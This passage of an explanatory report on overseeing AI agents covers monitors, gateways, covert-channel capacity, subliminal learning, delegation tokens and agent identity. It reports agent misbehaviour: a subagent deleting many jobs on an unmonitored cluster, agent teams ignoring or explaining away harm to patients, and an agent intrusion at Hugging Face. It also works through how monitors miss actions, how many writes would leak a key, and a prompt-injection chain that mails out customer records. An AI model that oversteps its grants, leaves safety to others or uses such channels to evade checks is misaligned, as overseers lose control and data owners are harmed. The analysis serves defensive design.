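False alarms are more disruptive when a monitor works live. An offline monitor that wrongly flags 1% of actions creates work for a reviewer. If a live monitor wrongly flagged 1% of actions at random, a session of 100 actions would have a 63% chance of at least one needless interruption. Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents, but the company does not use them in security evaluations because they flag too much of the legitimate work.

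This kind of monitoring also collects a lot of private information. A reasoning monitor reads what employees type to an agent, and the conversation may include files, customer records and passwords. Many employees would reasonably object to a sensor that recorded everything on their laptop. AgentSight limits the intrusion by discarding events from programs the agent did not start, but it still decrypts the agent's conversations.

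Outside customers face a related choice about how long a provider keeps their data. According to the security blog, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, although some customers have arrangements under which it keeps none. Anthropic's reason is that a harmful campaign can consist of requests that each look innocent, and the company says it caught several real attacks only by examining many requests over time. This is a good argument for keeping some records, but customers with strict confidentiality duties must accept the change or stop using those models.

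### Machines without a sensor

A host sensor records nothing on a machine where it is not installed. Such machines include the build server in the ten-action example, contractors' laptops, outside services, and the computers of organisations that test a company's models.

Anthropic had an incident of this kind internally. Its logging and offline monitors did not cover one employee's use of AI, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started subagents, also unmonitored, and one deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

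Every agent has to call a model, and the service that runs the model can record the call even if the agent's machine has no sensor. An operator could compare those records with its list of monitored machines to find agents it did not know about. Anthropic is building controls into its internal model service so that employees can't accidentally run agents with weaker safeguards. These controls are a form of chokepoint oversight, applied at the model interface. They would not cover an agent that used another company's model or ran an openly available one on its own machine.

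## Whether every other route can be closed

A gateway would be enough by itself if operators could close every other route by which an agent acts or sends out information. Supporters of a single inspection point think operators can close enough of these routes, while the other two views assume that some will stay open. Operators can close most of the large routes, with drawbacks that vary with the agent's job, but nobody has found a way to close all the small ones in a system that people still want to use.

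### Four blind spots in local execution

Most local execution, such as reading source code or running tests, is harmless, but four cases cause problems for a gateway: effects that never leave the machine, programs that run later or elsewhere, built-in tools that bypass the gateway, and unexpected content sent to permitted destinations.

In an example from Aravind, an agent asked to tidy a project folder may delete settings that the developer wanted to keep. No gateway, proxy or outside service would record this, but the host sensor would record the deletion, and the command would be visible at the model interface. An operator can limit such damage by giving the agent a disposable copy of the project in a container. The developer then has to set up the copy, do without any local tools missing from it, and merge the results. Aravind notes that developers often don't want to configure full isolation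 for every session, and that a shell inside a container can still run the wrong command. Frequent backups take less effort and make most mistakes reversible, but they don't help if the agent reads a file it shouldn't have.

A program that the agent writes may run after the agent has finished, or on another machine. In the ten-action example, the commit led to a build and a deployment that only the resources' own logs recorded. The same gap can occur on a single machine. If the agent edits a script and the developer runs it the next morning, a sensor like AgentSight would discard the script's events, because it keeps only events from programs that the agent started. A sensor that recorded every process would keep them, but an investigator would still have to work out that the agent had changed the file. To close this route, an operator has to treat the agent's files as untrusted wherever they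 go, run them without credentials, and have a person review them before anything important depends on them. For a team that deploys many times a day, that review could take up much of the time the agent saved.

Built-in tools can do the same work as the tools behind the gateway, and the models in Kodathala's tests used the built-in ones instead. When a model uses a built-in tool, the model interface records each request, the host sensor records the process, and a company database logs the connection if the tool makes one. An operator who removed the shell from a coding agent would have to replace it with a long list of narrow tools and keep adding to that list.

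The operator could instead keep the shell and check each command, but such checks are imprecise because a command's text corresponds only loosely to its effect. AgentWall's error over the temporary folder came from a rule against deleting the entire file system. The rule matched because every full path starts with a slash, which on its own stands for the whole file system.

When an agent sends data to a permitted destination, the monitored channel records the traffic, but the content may not be what the operator expected. Files could leave Claude Cowork this way, through an approved address. The receiving service has the fullest record, but that helps only if the company can read it. A company can avoid some outside services by running its own copy of them, such as a package registry, but somebody has to maintain the copy, and new packages arrive late. A fixed format is rarely practical for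 messages to people.

In the first three cases, an operator can add an observer that records what the gateway misses. This helps less with permitted destinations, because even a complete record of a message may not reveal what it conveys.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The system prevents the program from reading anything the customer has not granted, but the program can still harm the customer by giving wrong results or by passing the data to the program's owner. Wrong results leave evidence, but a leak generally does not. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing information to anyone except its caller. An agent that reads customer records raises the same problem, except that the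 recipient could be anyone who can insert instructions into what the agent reads.

A side channel is a route that carries information but wasn't meant to, and it becomes a covert channel when someone deliberately uses it to send messages. Lampson used "covert channel" more narrowly, for routes such as a program's effect on system load. He listed two other routes separately: storage that the program can write and someone else can read, and legitimate output, such as the bill for running the program, which the program's owner has to receive.

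Later writers mostly divided covert channels into storage channels, in which one program changes something that another can read, and timing channels, in which one program affects how long something takes for another. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, says the two do not differ fundamentally in theory. They do differ in practice for anyone keeping logs, because some timing channels are impractical to audit.

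Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, where the confined program calls no other program. He called this rule "quite impractical" because it must forbid even innocuous requests to the operating system, which can leak information. A more workable rule lets the program call others that are trusted or confined in the same way. The confined program must also keep no memory between calls, a condition that an agent breaks if it saves notes for its next task.

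For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines in advance what goes into them. For example, the customer could compute the bill from published prices, and the program could only accept or refuse the job. Silverlock's ledger agent is partly masked, because a trusted program writes the summary in a fixed format, but the agent's results still determine the totals.

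Masking a covert channel may require the operating system to slow the program down or create meaningless activity to hide what the program is doing. Lampson expected this to reduce efficiency greatly, and suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might limit its rate instead. Steven Lipner took up the problem in 1975 and found, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

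Lampson also doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. This seems to be the strongest objection to relying on full closure, because an operator may be able to close every channel on a list without being able to show that the list is complete. Coverage is hard to measure for the same reason.

### Noninterference as the definition of full closure

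Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what complete closure would mean. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Let *w* be any sequence of commands by any users, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with the first group's commands removed. The first group is noninterfering if, for every *w* and every user *u* in the second group:

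what *u* sees after *w* = what *u* sees after purge(*w*)

An agent has sent an outsider nothing if the outsider always sees the same thing when we delete all the agent's actions from any possible history of the system and run the rest again. For example, an outsider who asks for a file that did not originally exist must get the same "not found" reply even if the agent has since created it.

This definition is demanding because it covers every possible history and every output in the model, including error messages. But a proof applies only to the model. Goguen and Meseguer leave out anything users learn outside the system or infer by combining facts they are allowed to know.

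Useful agents generally fail this test, because their work is supposed to change what somebody sees. The definition can apply to selected commands, so an operator could require that nothing the agent does affects outsiders except posting an approved summary. This is a sensible goal for a confined agent, but it does not limit what the summary conveys.

The definition can also be stricter than necessary. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, describes a machine with a single switch that any user can flip. One user's flip changes what another sees, so the first user interferes with the second. But if other people are also flipping the switch, and an even or odd number of their flips is equally likely, its position tells the observer nothing about the first user. The amount of information that gets through each time the observer looks is:

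capacity = 1 − H(*q*)

Here *q* is the probability that the other people made an even number of flips, and H(*q*) is the observer's uncertainty about that, in bits. The capacity is zero at *q* = 0.5 and about 0.53 bits at *q* = 0.9. If the observer knows exactly what the others did, it is a full bit. Noise therefore protects a secret only while the observer can't predict or control the noise. Noninterference avoids this dependence because it has to hold whatever the other people do.

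### How much a narrow channel can carry

If an operator can't close a channel, the next best thing is to know its capacity, the highest rate at which information can cross it without error. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives Claude Shannon's definition for a channel without noise: the logarithm of the number of different messages that can be sent in a given time, divided by that time, as the time becomes very long.

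Suppose an agent can write to a place that an outsider can read. It makes *r* writes per second, and each write can take any of *N* values that the outsider can tell apart. In *t* seconds the agent makes *rt* writes, so there are *N*^(*rt*) possible messages. The capacity is:

C = log₂(*N*^(*rt*)) ÷ *t* = *r* log₂ *N* bits per second

With 1,024 values and one write a second, the channel carries 10 bits a second, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Sending a 256-bit encryption key takes 26 writes, or 26 seconds. At one write a minute, it takes 26 minutes.

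The formula also shows that limiting the number of writes works better than limiting the number of values. Halving the writes halves the capacity, while halving the values from 1,024 to 512 reduces it only from 10 bits a second to 9. Even if the operator allows just two values, such as "passed" and "failed", the agent can still send out the key in 256 writes. A strict output format therefore helps less than it may seem to, unless the operator also limits how often the agent can use it. A free-text field has so many possible values that one message can carry the whole key.

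### The Orange Book thresholds

The US Defense Department had to decide how much leakage to tolerate in computers that held classified information. Its 1985 evaluation standard, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (usually called the Orange Book), addresses this in a chapter titled *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The chapter classes any rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepts rates below 1 bit per second in most settings, but recommends that, where possible, the system be able to audit any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

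| Capacity | Status under the guideline | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Threshold for "high" | About 3 seconds |
| 10 bits per second (one write a second in the example) | Above the generally acceptable level | 26 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | About 4 minutes |
| 0.17 bits per second (one write a minute) | Acceptable, but the system should be able to audit it | 26 minutes |
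| 0.1 bits per second | Threshold for auditing | About 43 minutes |

Gligor criticises the guideline's thresholds because they don't depend on what the system protects, and compares two cases. The first is an archive of up to 10,000 satellite images. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold, would leak about 18 images an hour, or less than 0.2% of the archive. Gligor considers this threat negligible, partly because anyone using the channel for long enough to matter would probably be caught. The second is a system that creates 64-bit keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second, which could meet the guideline in most settings, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second, so that a key expires before all of it can leak.

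For the 256-bit key, the same eight-hour rule would limit the agent to about one write every 19 minutes. Few operators would accept that limit for an agent that posts comments or updates tickets.

An audit may show that somebody used a channel, but Gligor points out that it generally can't show what leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it. Ordinary activity can also look the same as covert use, so an operator who investigates every suspicious pattern will spend a lot of time on innocent ones.

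Adding noise is another option, though how much it slows the system varies widely. Gligor reports that giving programs a deliberately imprecise clock slowed one system by only 5–6%. Running extra programs to create interference cut the capacity of typical channels by up to 75%, but also slowed the system. In the example with one write a second, a 75% cut would leave 2.5 bits per second, enough to leak the key in under two minutes.

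Moskowitz and Kang show how much added noise can slow a system. They describe a database in which an update goes through only if every party agrees, so one party could use its vote to send a message. The designer can hide that vote by making parties refuse at random. By Moskowitz and Kang's formula, an ordinary update takes about five attempts on average when 15 parties each refuse 10% of the time, and about 28 when each refuses 20% of the time. They want to avoid "a secure brick". Their own device, which relays messages and randomises the timing of acknowledgements, can reduce leakage without this loss of performance when both sides respond at about the same speed.

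Capacity is also a poor guide to short messages, because it is an average over a very long time. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a channel that sends one bit in the first unit of time, another over the next two units, another over the next four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate falls towards zero and the channel's capacity is zero. It still delivers four bits without error in 15 units. They propose that a security policy should also state the length of message to guard against, how quickly the message could get out, and how accurately it would arrive.

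A rate limit can keep bulk data inside and give investigators time to act, but it can't keep a short secret safe indefinitely. Making each extra request slower than the last, for example, protects a large database well but a short fact very little. A limit on each agent may also fail to limit how much they send in total. If 26 agents could all read the same key and each made one write a minute, they could divide the key between them and send it within a minute.

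### Subliminal learning

All this assumes that somebody knows which values carry the message. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through training data that seems unrelated to it, even after people have inspected the data and removed everything suspicious. They called this effect subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated the experiment on smaller, openly available models:

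1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 examples.
3. They trained a "student" model on those examples, without showing it the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

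In the wolf experiment, the untrained student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training, this rose to 50.4% with the model's usual system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation), and to 97.9% with a different system prompt used in both training and testing. A filter for mentions of wolves would have found nothing, because the data contained only numbers.

The effect is also fragile. When Nief and colleagues trained the student with its usual system prompt and tested it with none, the figure never exceeded about 13%. The effect depended on LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters, and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. Some animals and some models showed no effect. Cloud and colleagues had found it more consistently in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish its training method, so Nief and colleagues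 could not tell whether the same explanation applies there.

Other researchers have found a similar but less fragile effect. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which a bias passed between different families of models through ordinary written answers, even after explicit references to the subject of the bias had been removed. None of the defences they tested could reliably detect the bias or remove it from the data, even when the defender knew what to look for. The paper also cites a study in which training on records of agents' work increased misbehaviour even after every harmful action had been removed from the records.

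Jürß and Liò had more success by examining each dataset as a whole. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answers to the same questions, and averaged the differences. They then found the 20 topics closest to that average. When they had a clean version of the teacher model for comparison, their best method found a related topic for 97% of the biases, with false matches in 7% of comparisons. Without the teacher model, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method often found only the general subject, such as religion instead of Catholicism. Each dataset also had a single bias throughout, which makes detection easier than it would be in practice.

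These experiments show that checking each item separately can miss a pattern spread across thousands of them. This is a reason to keep complete gateway records and analyse them together, especially if a company plans to train new models on its agents' output. The experiments are not evidence that agents can secretly send messages through a gateway, because the recipient has to train on the data and picks up a tendency, not a chosen message such as a key.

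### Small leaks and large actions

Supporters of a gateway can reply that side channels matter little, because an operator who controls large actions, such as deleting a database or paying the wrong person, prevents most of the possible harm even if a few bits of data leak each second.

This is a good argument when the harm depends on how much data is taken. Suppose a customer database has a million records of 1,000 bits each. At 10 bits per second, copying it would take more than three years. Closing the large routes therefore makes theft of the whole database impractical, and an operator would be wrong to make the agent much less useful in order to stop the remaining leakage. But copying a single record would take only 100 seconds, so the argument is much weaker if an attacker wants information about one particular person.

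It also fails when a small leak makes a large action possible. A key is short, but somebody who obtains it may be able to read the whole database without using the agent. Information coming in can be just as dangerous. Gligor gives the example of a program that prints a company's cheques. An unauthorised user who can send it even a short signal through a covert channel could make it print cheques that nobody should have approved.

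Keys are easier to deal with than most other secrets because operators can replace them. If a 256-bit credential expires after ten minutes and the agent can make only one write a minute, each with 1,024 possible values, at most 100 bits can leak before it expires. An attacker would still have to guess the other 156, which is not feasible. At one write a second, the whole key would leak in 26 seconds, so a short lifetime works only with a rate limit. Keeping the key at the gateway is better still.

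Neither method works for facts that stay sensitive. A company can't replace a patient's diagnosis after it leaks, and any usable channel can carry the single bit that reveals whether a merger will go ahead. The operator has to decide whether the agent needs to read such facts and, if it does, who can observe anything it does afterwards.

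## Whether oversight can follow work passed to other agents

An agent often starts subagents or calls agents that other companies run, so an operator who has closed most routes out of one agent's environment can still lose track of the work. A delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents who passed on the authority for an action. As the chain gets longer, the systems at its far end are less likely to have information about who asked for the action, what that person permitted, and which other actions belong to the same task.

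Existing standards can preserve the name of the person who made the request and limit what each agent may do. They do much less to connect related actions, and this gap matters most when several agents together cause harm that none would cause alone.

### What the far end of a chain doesn't know

Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) illustrates the problem with a client, an agent platform, and an agent or tool that the platform calls. The client proves its identity to the platform, and the platform separately proves its identity to the downstream agent. The client therefore relies on an agent it has never checked, and the downstream agent may receive only the platform's identity. Red Hat reports that requests between agents on its own platform carried no user identity, and that tools sometimes relied on shared keys with broad access.

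Some systems instead pass the user's own token down the chain. This preserves the user's name, but it gives every agent all the access the token allows. As in the ten-action example, the logs also don't show whether an agent or the user took an action.

An agent could call copies of itself or even train another model to help it, as Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents*. Each of these subagents can malfunction or come under attack, and stopping the first agent may not stop the rest. Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when an agent has created a subagent. AgentSight now does this for processes on one machine, but its process tree would not include a subagent that a service starts elsewhere.

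### The confused deputy

A program that works for several people can misuse its authority without malfunctioning. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler, which turned users' code into programs, had permission to write to its own directory so it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change this file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, and the billing information was lost.

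Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It was supposed to use its own authority to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one applied. Banning debugging output from the directory would have blocked some legitimate requests, and protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

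Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

An agent can get data it shouldn't see by asking another agent for it. Suppose a company's records agent can read every customer's file, and a supplier's agent, which should see only one customer's file, asks it for a second customer's. If the records agent uses its own credential, the database allows the request. If it can use only the permissions the supplier's agent passes on, it can't open the second file.

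Capabilities help less with prompt injection. Hidden text in a file has no authority, but it can lead an agent to misuse a capability the user deliberately gave it. The agent can do only what that capability allows, which may still be harmful.

### Narrowing a credential at each hop

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving applications limited access to accounts, includes a way to replace a credential each time work passes to another program. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues specify it in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Suppose a developer's agent wants a subagent to look up customer records:

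1. The harness sends two tokens to an authorisation server, which issues credentials. One names the developer and the parent agent, and the other identifies the subagent.
2. The harness says which system the new token is for and what access the subagent needs.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. The developer's token may include a field called "may_act", which lists who is allowed to act for the developer.
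4. The server issues a new token, and the subagent presents it to the database.

The new token can work in two ways. Under impersonation, it names only the developer, and the database can't tell that an agent is involved. Under delegation, it also names the subagent as the current actor, with the parent agent nested inside as an earlier one:

| Field | Example | May the database use it to decide on access? |
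|---|---|---|
| Subject | The developer | Yes |
| Current actor | The subagent | Yes |
| Earlier actor | The parent agent | No |
| Audience | The customer database | Yes |
| Scope | Read customer records | Yes |
| Expiry | One minute from now | Yes |

With this token, the database log can record who asked and which agent acted. Other systems will reject the token if they check its audience field.

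RFC 8693 doesn't guarantee that access gets narrower, because that depends on the server's policy. The way clients request access can also make it broader than intended. A client that asks for permission to read and send at both a database and a mail service is asking for all four combinations, though it may need only two.

The standard treats earlier actors as "informational only", so a database that follows it can't refuse a request because it passed through an untrusted supplier's agent. The standard also doesn't specify how to preserve and check the whole chain over several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to do this, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. An April version (IETF, 2026) specifies when recipients may treat the nested names as authoritative. *OAuth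 Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to describe agents that act for users across organisations. These are individual drafts, so the formats may change or never become standards.

Cancelling an agent's token does not necessarily stop the subagents it has passed work to, because a token exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If a subagent receives a one-hour token and the operator cancels the parent's token ten minutes later, the subagent may be able to continue for another 50 minutes. A one-minute token would limit the delay to at most a minute, but the subagent would have to keep getting new tokens.

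### What proof of possession adds

An existing standard can supply the second key that makes a stolen credential useless in the Agent Access Model. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, or RFC 9449, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes how to tie a token to a private key that stays with the program entitled to use the token. For each request, the program signs a short proof containing the type of request, the address without any search terms, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The server may also require the proof to include a recent value it chose. It then checks the signature against the public key tied to the token.

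The proof leaves out the body of the request and most of its headers, so a proof sent with a request to send mail is valid whether the message contains a greeting or a thousand customer records. Fett and colleagues chose this to keep the method simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to prevent changes to the request on the way.

The method also does not protect against untrusted code running inside the program that uses the key. Such code may be unable to copy the key, but it can get valid signatures while the program is online. Similarly, an agent that follows hidden instructions can get valid signatures if its harness signs whatever it requests. These signatures are authentic, so checking them would not lead the database to refuse the requests.

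Together, the two standards can show that a particular subagent made a request on a particular person's behalf. Neither describes the task or records what other agents have done toward it. Silverlock mentions a newer proposal, AAuth, which gives each running agent its own identity and can describe its mission, but it is also unfinished.

### Two subagents that stay within their grants

Suppose a company asks an agent to email its outside accountant the number of customers with overdue bills. This parent agent is allowed to read customer records and send mail. It starts one subagent that can only read records and another that can only send mail. Each subagent gets a new credential that covers only its own task and requires proof of possession.

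1. The reading subagent queries the customer database. The database confirms that the subagent may read the records, and returns them.
2. The reading subagent passes the records to the parent. One record contains hidden text asking for the full list to go to another outside address.
3. The parent follows this instruction and gives the list to the mailing subagent.
4. The mailing subagent sends it. The mail service confirms that the subagent may send mail, and delivers the message.

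Both checks give the correct answer about the agent in front of them. Even a rule that no agent may send mail outside the company after reading customer records would not prevent the leak, if the system applied it to each agent's own requests:

| | Queried customer records | Sent mail outside | Does the rule block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | No | No | No |
| Reading subagent | Yes | No | No |
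| Mailing subagent | No | Yes | No |
| Task as a whole | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The per-agent rule blocks a message only if the agent sending it has already read the records, so it would have blocked the message if the parent had done all the work itself. Dividing the work made each credential narrower, but the two grants together still allow everything the parent was allowed to do. A rule for the whole task blocks the message if any agent in the task has already read the records, whichever agent tries to send it.

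Dividing permissions still protects against some attacks. Someone who steals the reading subagent's credential can't send mail with it, and hidden text that reaches only that subagent can't make it email anyone directly. The operator could also limit the mailing subagent to the accountant's address, which would stop this message but not one that sent the accountant the full records.

Delegation tokens would help an investigator who had both the database log and the mail log match the two actions afterwards, because both tokens name the same developer and parent. This would work only if the parent had a separate identity for each task. The mail service could not match them when the message arrived, because it had no access to the database log.

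Under the Agent Access Model, the task-wide ceiling and the one-way permission rule apply to every subagent in the task. With shared state, the mailing subagent would therefore lose its permission to write freely to outside addresses before the reading subagent received the records. Silverlock requires the store of task state to process changes one at a time and each enforcement point to discard saved decisions. Otherwise, a mailing subagent running in parallel might use an old approval just after the records arrived.

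The accountant can still get the number of overdue accounts in a fixed-format message, as in the ledger example. But the rule also blocks harmless messages that don't fit the format. In a long task with many subagents, one protected read could stop several of them from finishing work unrelated to customers. The operator could run that work as a separate task, but somebody then has to make sure that no customer data passes between the two tasks.

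Shared state is much harder to maintain between companies. If the mailing agent belongs to a supplier, it probably doesn't check the first company's record of the task, and the first company can't verify whether it does. The safest approach is to treat any message to an outside agent as data leaving the company and apply the restrictions before the handover. This is often inconvenient because the outside agent may need the data to do its job.

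### When each agent leaves safety to the others

A team of agents can also do harm without an attacker and without any agent taking an obviously wrong action. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all ran on the same model. They tested each of five Claude models in a team of one manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another.

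In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records to work from, and the researchers tested each program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

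No program could meet both the safety and cost targets. Catching 95% of the 28 sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs $108,000. Discharging the other 73 patients adds $36,500, for an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases caught, and they ran most combinations of model and team arrangement about 30 times.

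Teams built less safe programs than single agents did. The score fell by about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the others fell by between 12 and 17. A test of a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave.

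Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Another Claude model read the transcripts and marked whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. When agents in a team noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

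The researchers then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after they accounted for these three behaviours:

| Arrangement | Gain in safety score over the ordinary team | Gain remaining | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points | 76% |
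| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document set out safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing the work. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts without making them test the whole program. Only the lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and this combination was also the most reliable remedy for the recommender.

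Several more obvious remedies were unreliable. The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program.

The explanation is probably less certain than the 84% figure suggests. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels. The three behaviours also explained the gap less well in the recommender task, where Opus 4.7 was the only model for which they consistently accounted for part of it. The evidence for the remedies is stronger, because the researchers tested those directly. They also found that an independent ethics lead improved consulting proposals by teams of Opus 4.1 agents. All the models came from Anthropic, though, so other companies' models may behave differently.

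A monitor that checks each agent would have trouble detecting this failure. Every coder could complete its assigned part, and every action could appear in the log, yet nobody would have tested the finished program. Coverage would still be complete because it counts only the actions agents take, not the missing test. An operator could instead require a test of the whole result before anyone uses it.

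The most effective remedy, a safety lead, also conflicts with narrow credentials because the lead needs access to every part of the work. That access makes it a more valuable target and a possible confused deputy. An operator could reduce the risk by letting the lead read everything but requiring another check before its changes take effect. This role would be weaker than the one Srinivasan and colleagues tested.

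### Agents that no operator has registered

Everything above assumes that somebody knows which agents exist. The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues proposes three ways to make agents visible to people outside the team that runs them:

- An agent identifier tells others that they are dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. It could be a header on a request, linked to a card that lists the agent's user, its permissions, and whether another agent started it.
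- An activity log records some of the agent's inputs and outputs, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. They could combine several logs to study how subagents affected one another.
- Real-time monitoring flags problems as they occur. It could flag an agent that runs a large number of subagents, or detect harm that appears only when several agents' actions are combined.

These measures are easiest for a deployer, a company that runs agents or models for its users, because it already handles the inputs and outputs. But people can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run an agent on a private machine without a deployer.

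Chan and colleagues suggest working through two other kinds of company in such cases. Compute providers, which rent out hardware, could look for very large deployments and ask for proof that the customer monitors its agents. This would not catch a single agent running on a laptop. Tool and service providers could refuse agents that lack an approved identifier. A bank, for example, might require one before accepting a payment. This check applies wherever the agent runs, but an agent may be able to avoid it by using the ordinary website as a person would. The bank might then need proof that its customer is human, which agents may learn to fake.

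In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat identifiers as one part of a wider set of shared systems. Identity binding would link an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties. Certification would let others check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. Chan, Wei and colleagues also propose ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

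Some of these systems are useful much sooner than others. Chan and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that a company can benefit from a way to undo its own agents' mistakes even if nobody else has one, while an identifier is useful only if others recognise it. Progress has nevertheless been greatest on identity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports the strongest agreement on giving agents their own identity credentials, and describes systems for detecting and remedying harm as less mature.

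A complete delegation chain would help to establish what happened, but courts and regulators would still have to divide the legal responsibility. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU's AI Act assumes clear roles for the companies that provide a model, build a system with it and use that system. With agents, each of these companies may lack information that another has.

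### Tracing an agent through its model provider

An agent without an identifier may still call a model that a company hosts, and that company can link the call to a customer's account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this link after an agent causes harm. An authorised investigator places a distinctive signal, such as an unusual reference code, in something the agent is about to read. The investigator then gives the company the signal and a narrow time window, and the company searches its logs for a match to find the account.

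A 2026 incident shows why this could help. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected and contained an intrusion by an agent, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the evaluation that had led to the intrusion. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic. The companies connected the two events only when their investigations converged.

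Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide. When the operator is trying to hide, their method uses signals that the agent needs to do its task, so removing a signal also makes the agent less useful. The researchers accept that ordinary investigations can trace individual incidents, but argue that such investigations are too slow for the number of incidents that agents may cause.

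The method works only if the investigator can reach the agent while it is still active and the provider has kept its logs. If the provider keeps no data for a customer, it would have nothing to search. A match would identify an account, but a company that runs hundreds of subagents through one account would still need its own records to find out who started the one responsible. The method doesn't cover agents that run an open-weight model entirely on the operator's own machines.

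### Privacy, concentration of power and evasion

The more work and personal business people give to agents, the more records about those agents reveal about people. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that governments or deployers could use such records for surveillance, and that the records may count as personal data under laws such as the EU's GDPR. Delegation chains can also reveal which suppliers and internal systems a company uses. This is a good reason to show each recipient only part of a chain, as some of Prasad and colleagues' formats would allow, although this also limits how much of the chain the recipient can check.

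Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more detail only where the risk is higher, and releasing identifiable records only for a compelling reason. The limit on release depends on whoever controls access to the records, and somebody still has to store them.

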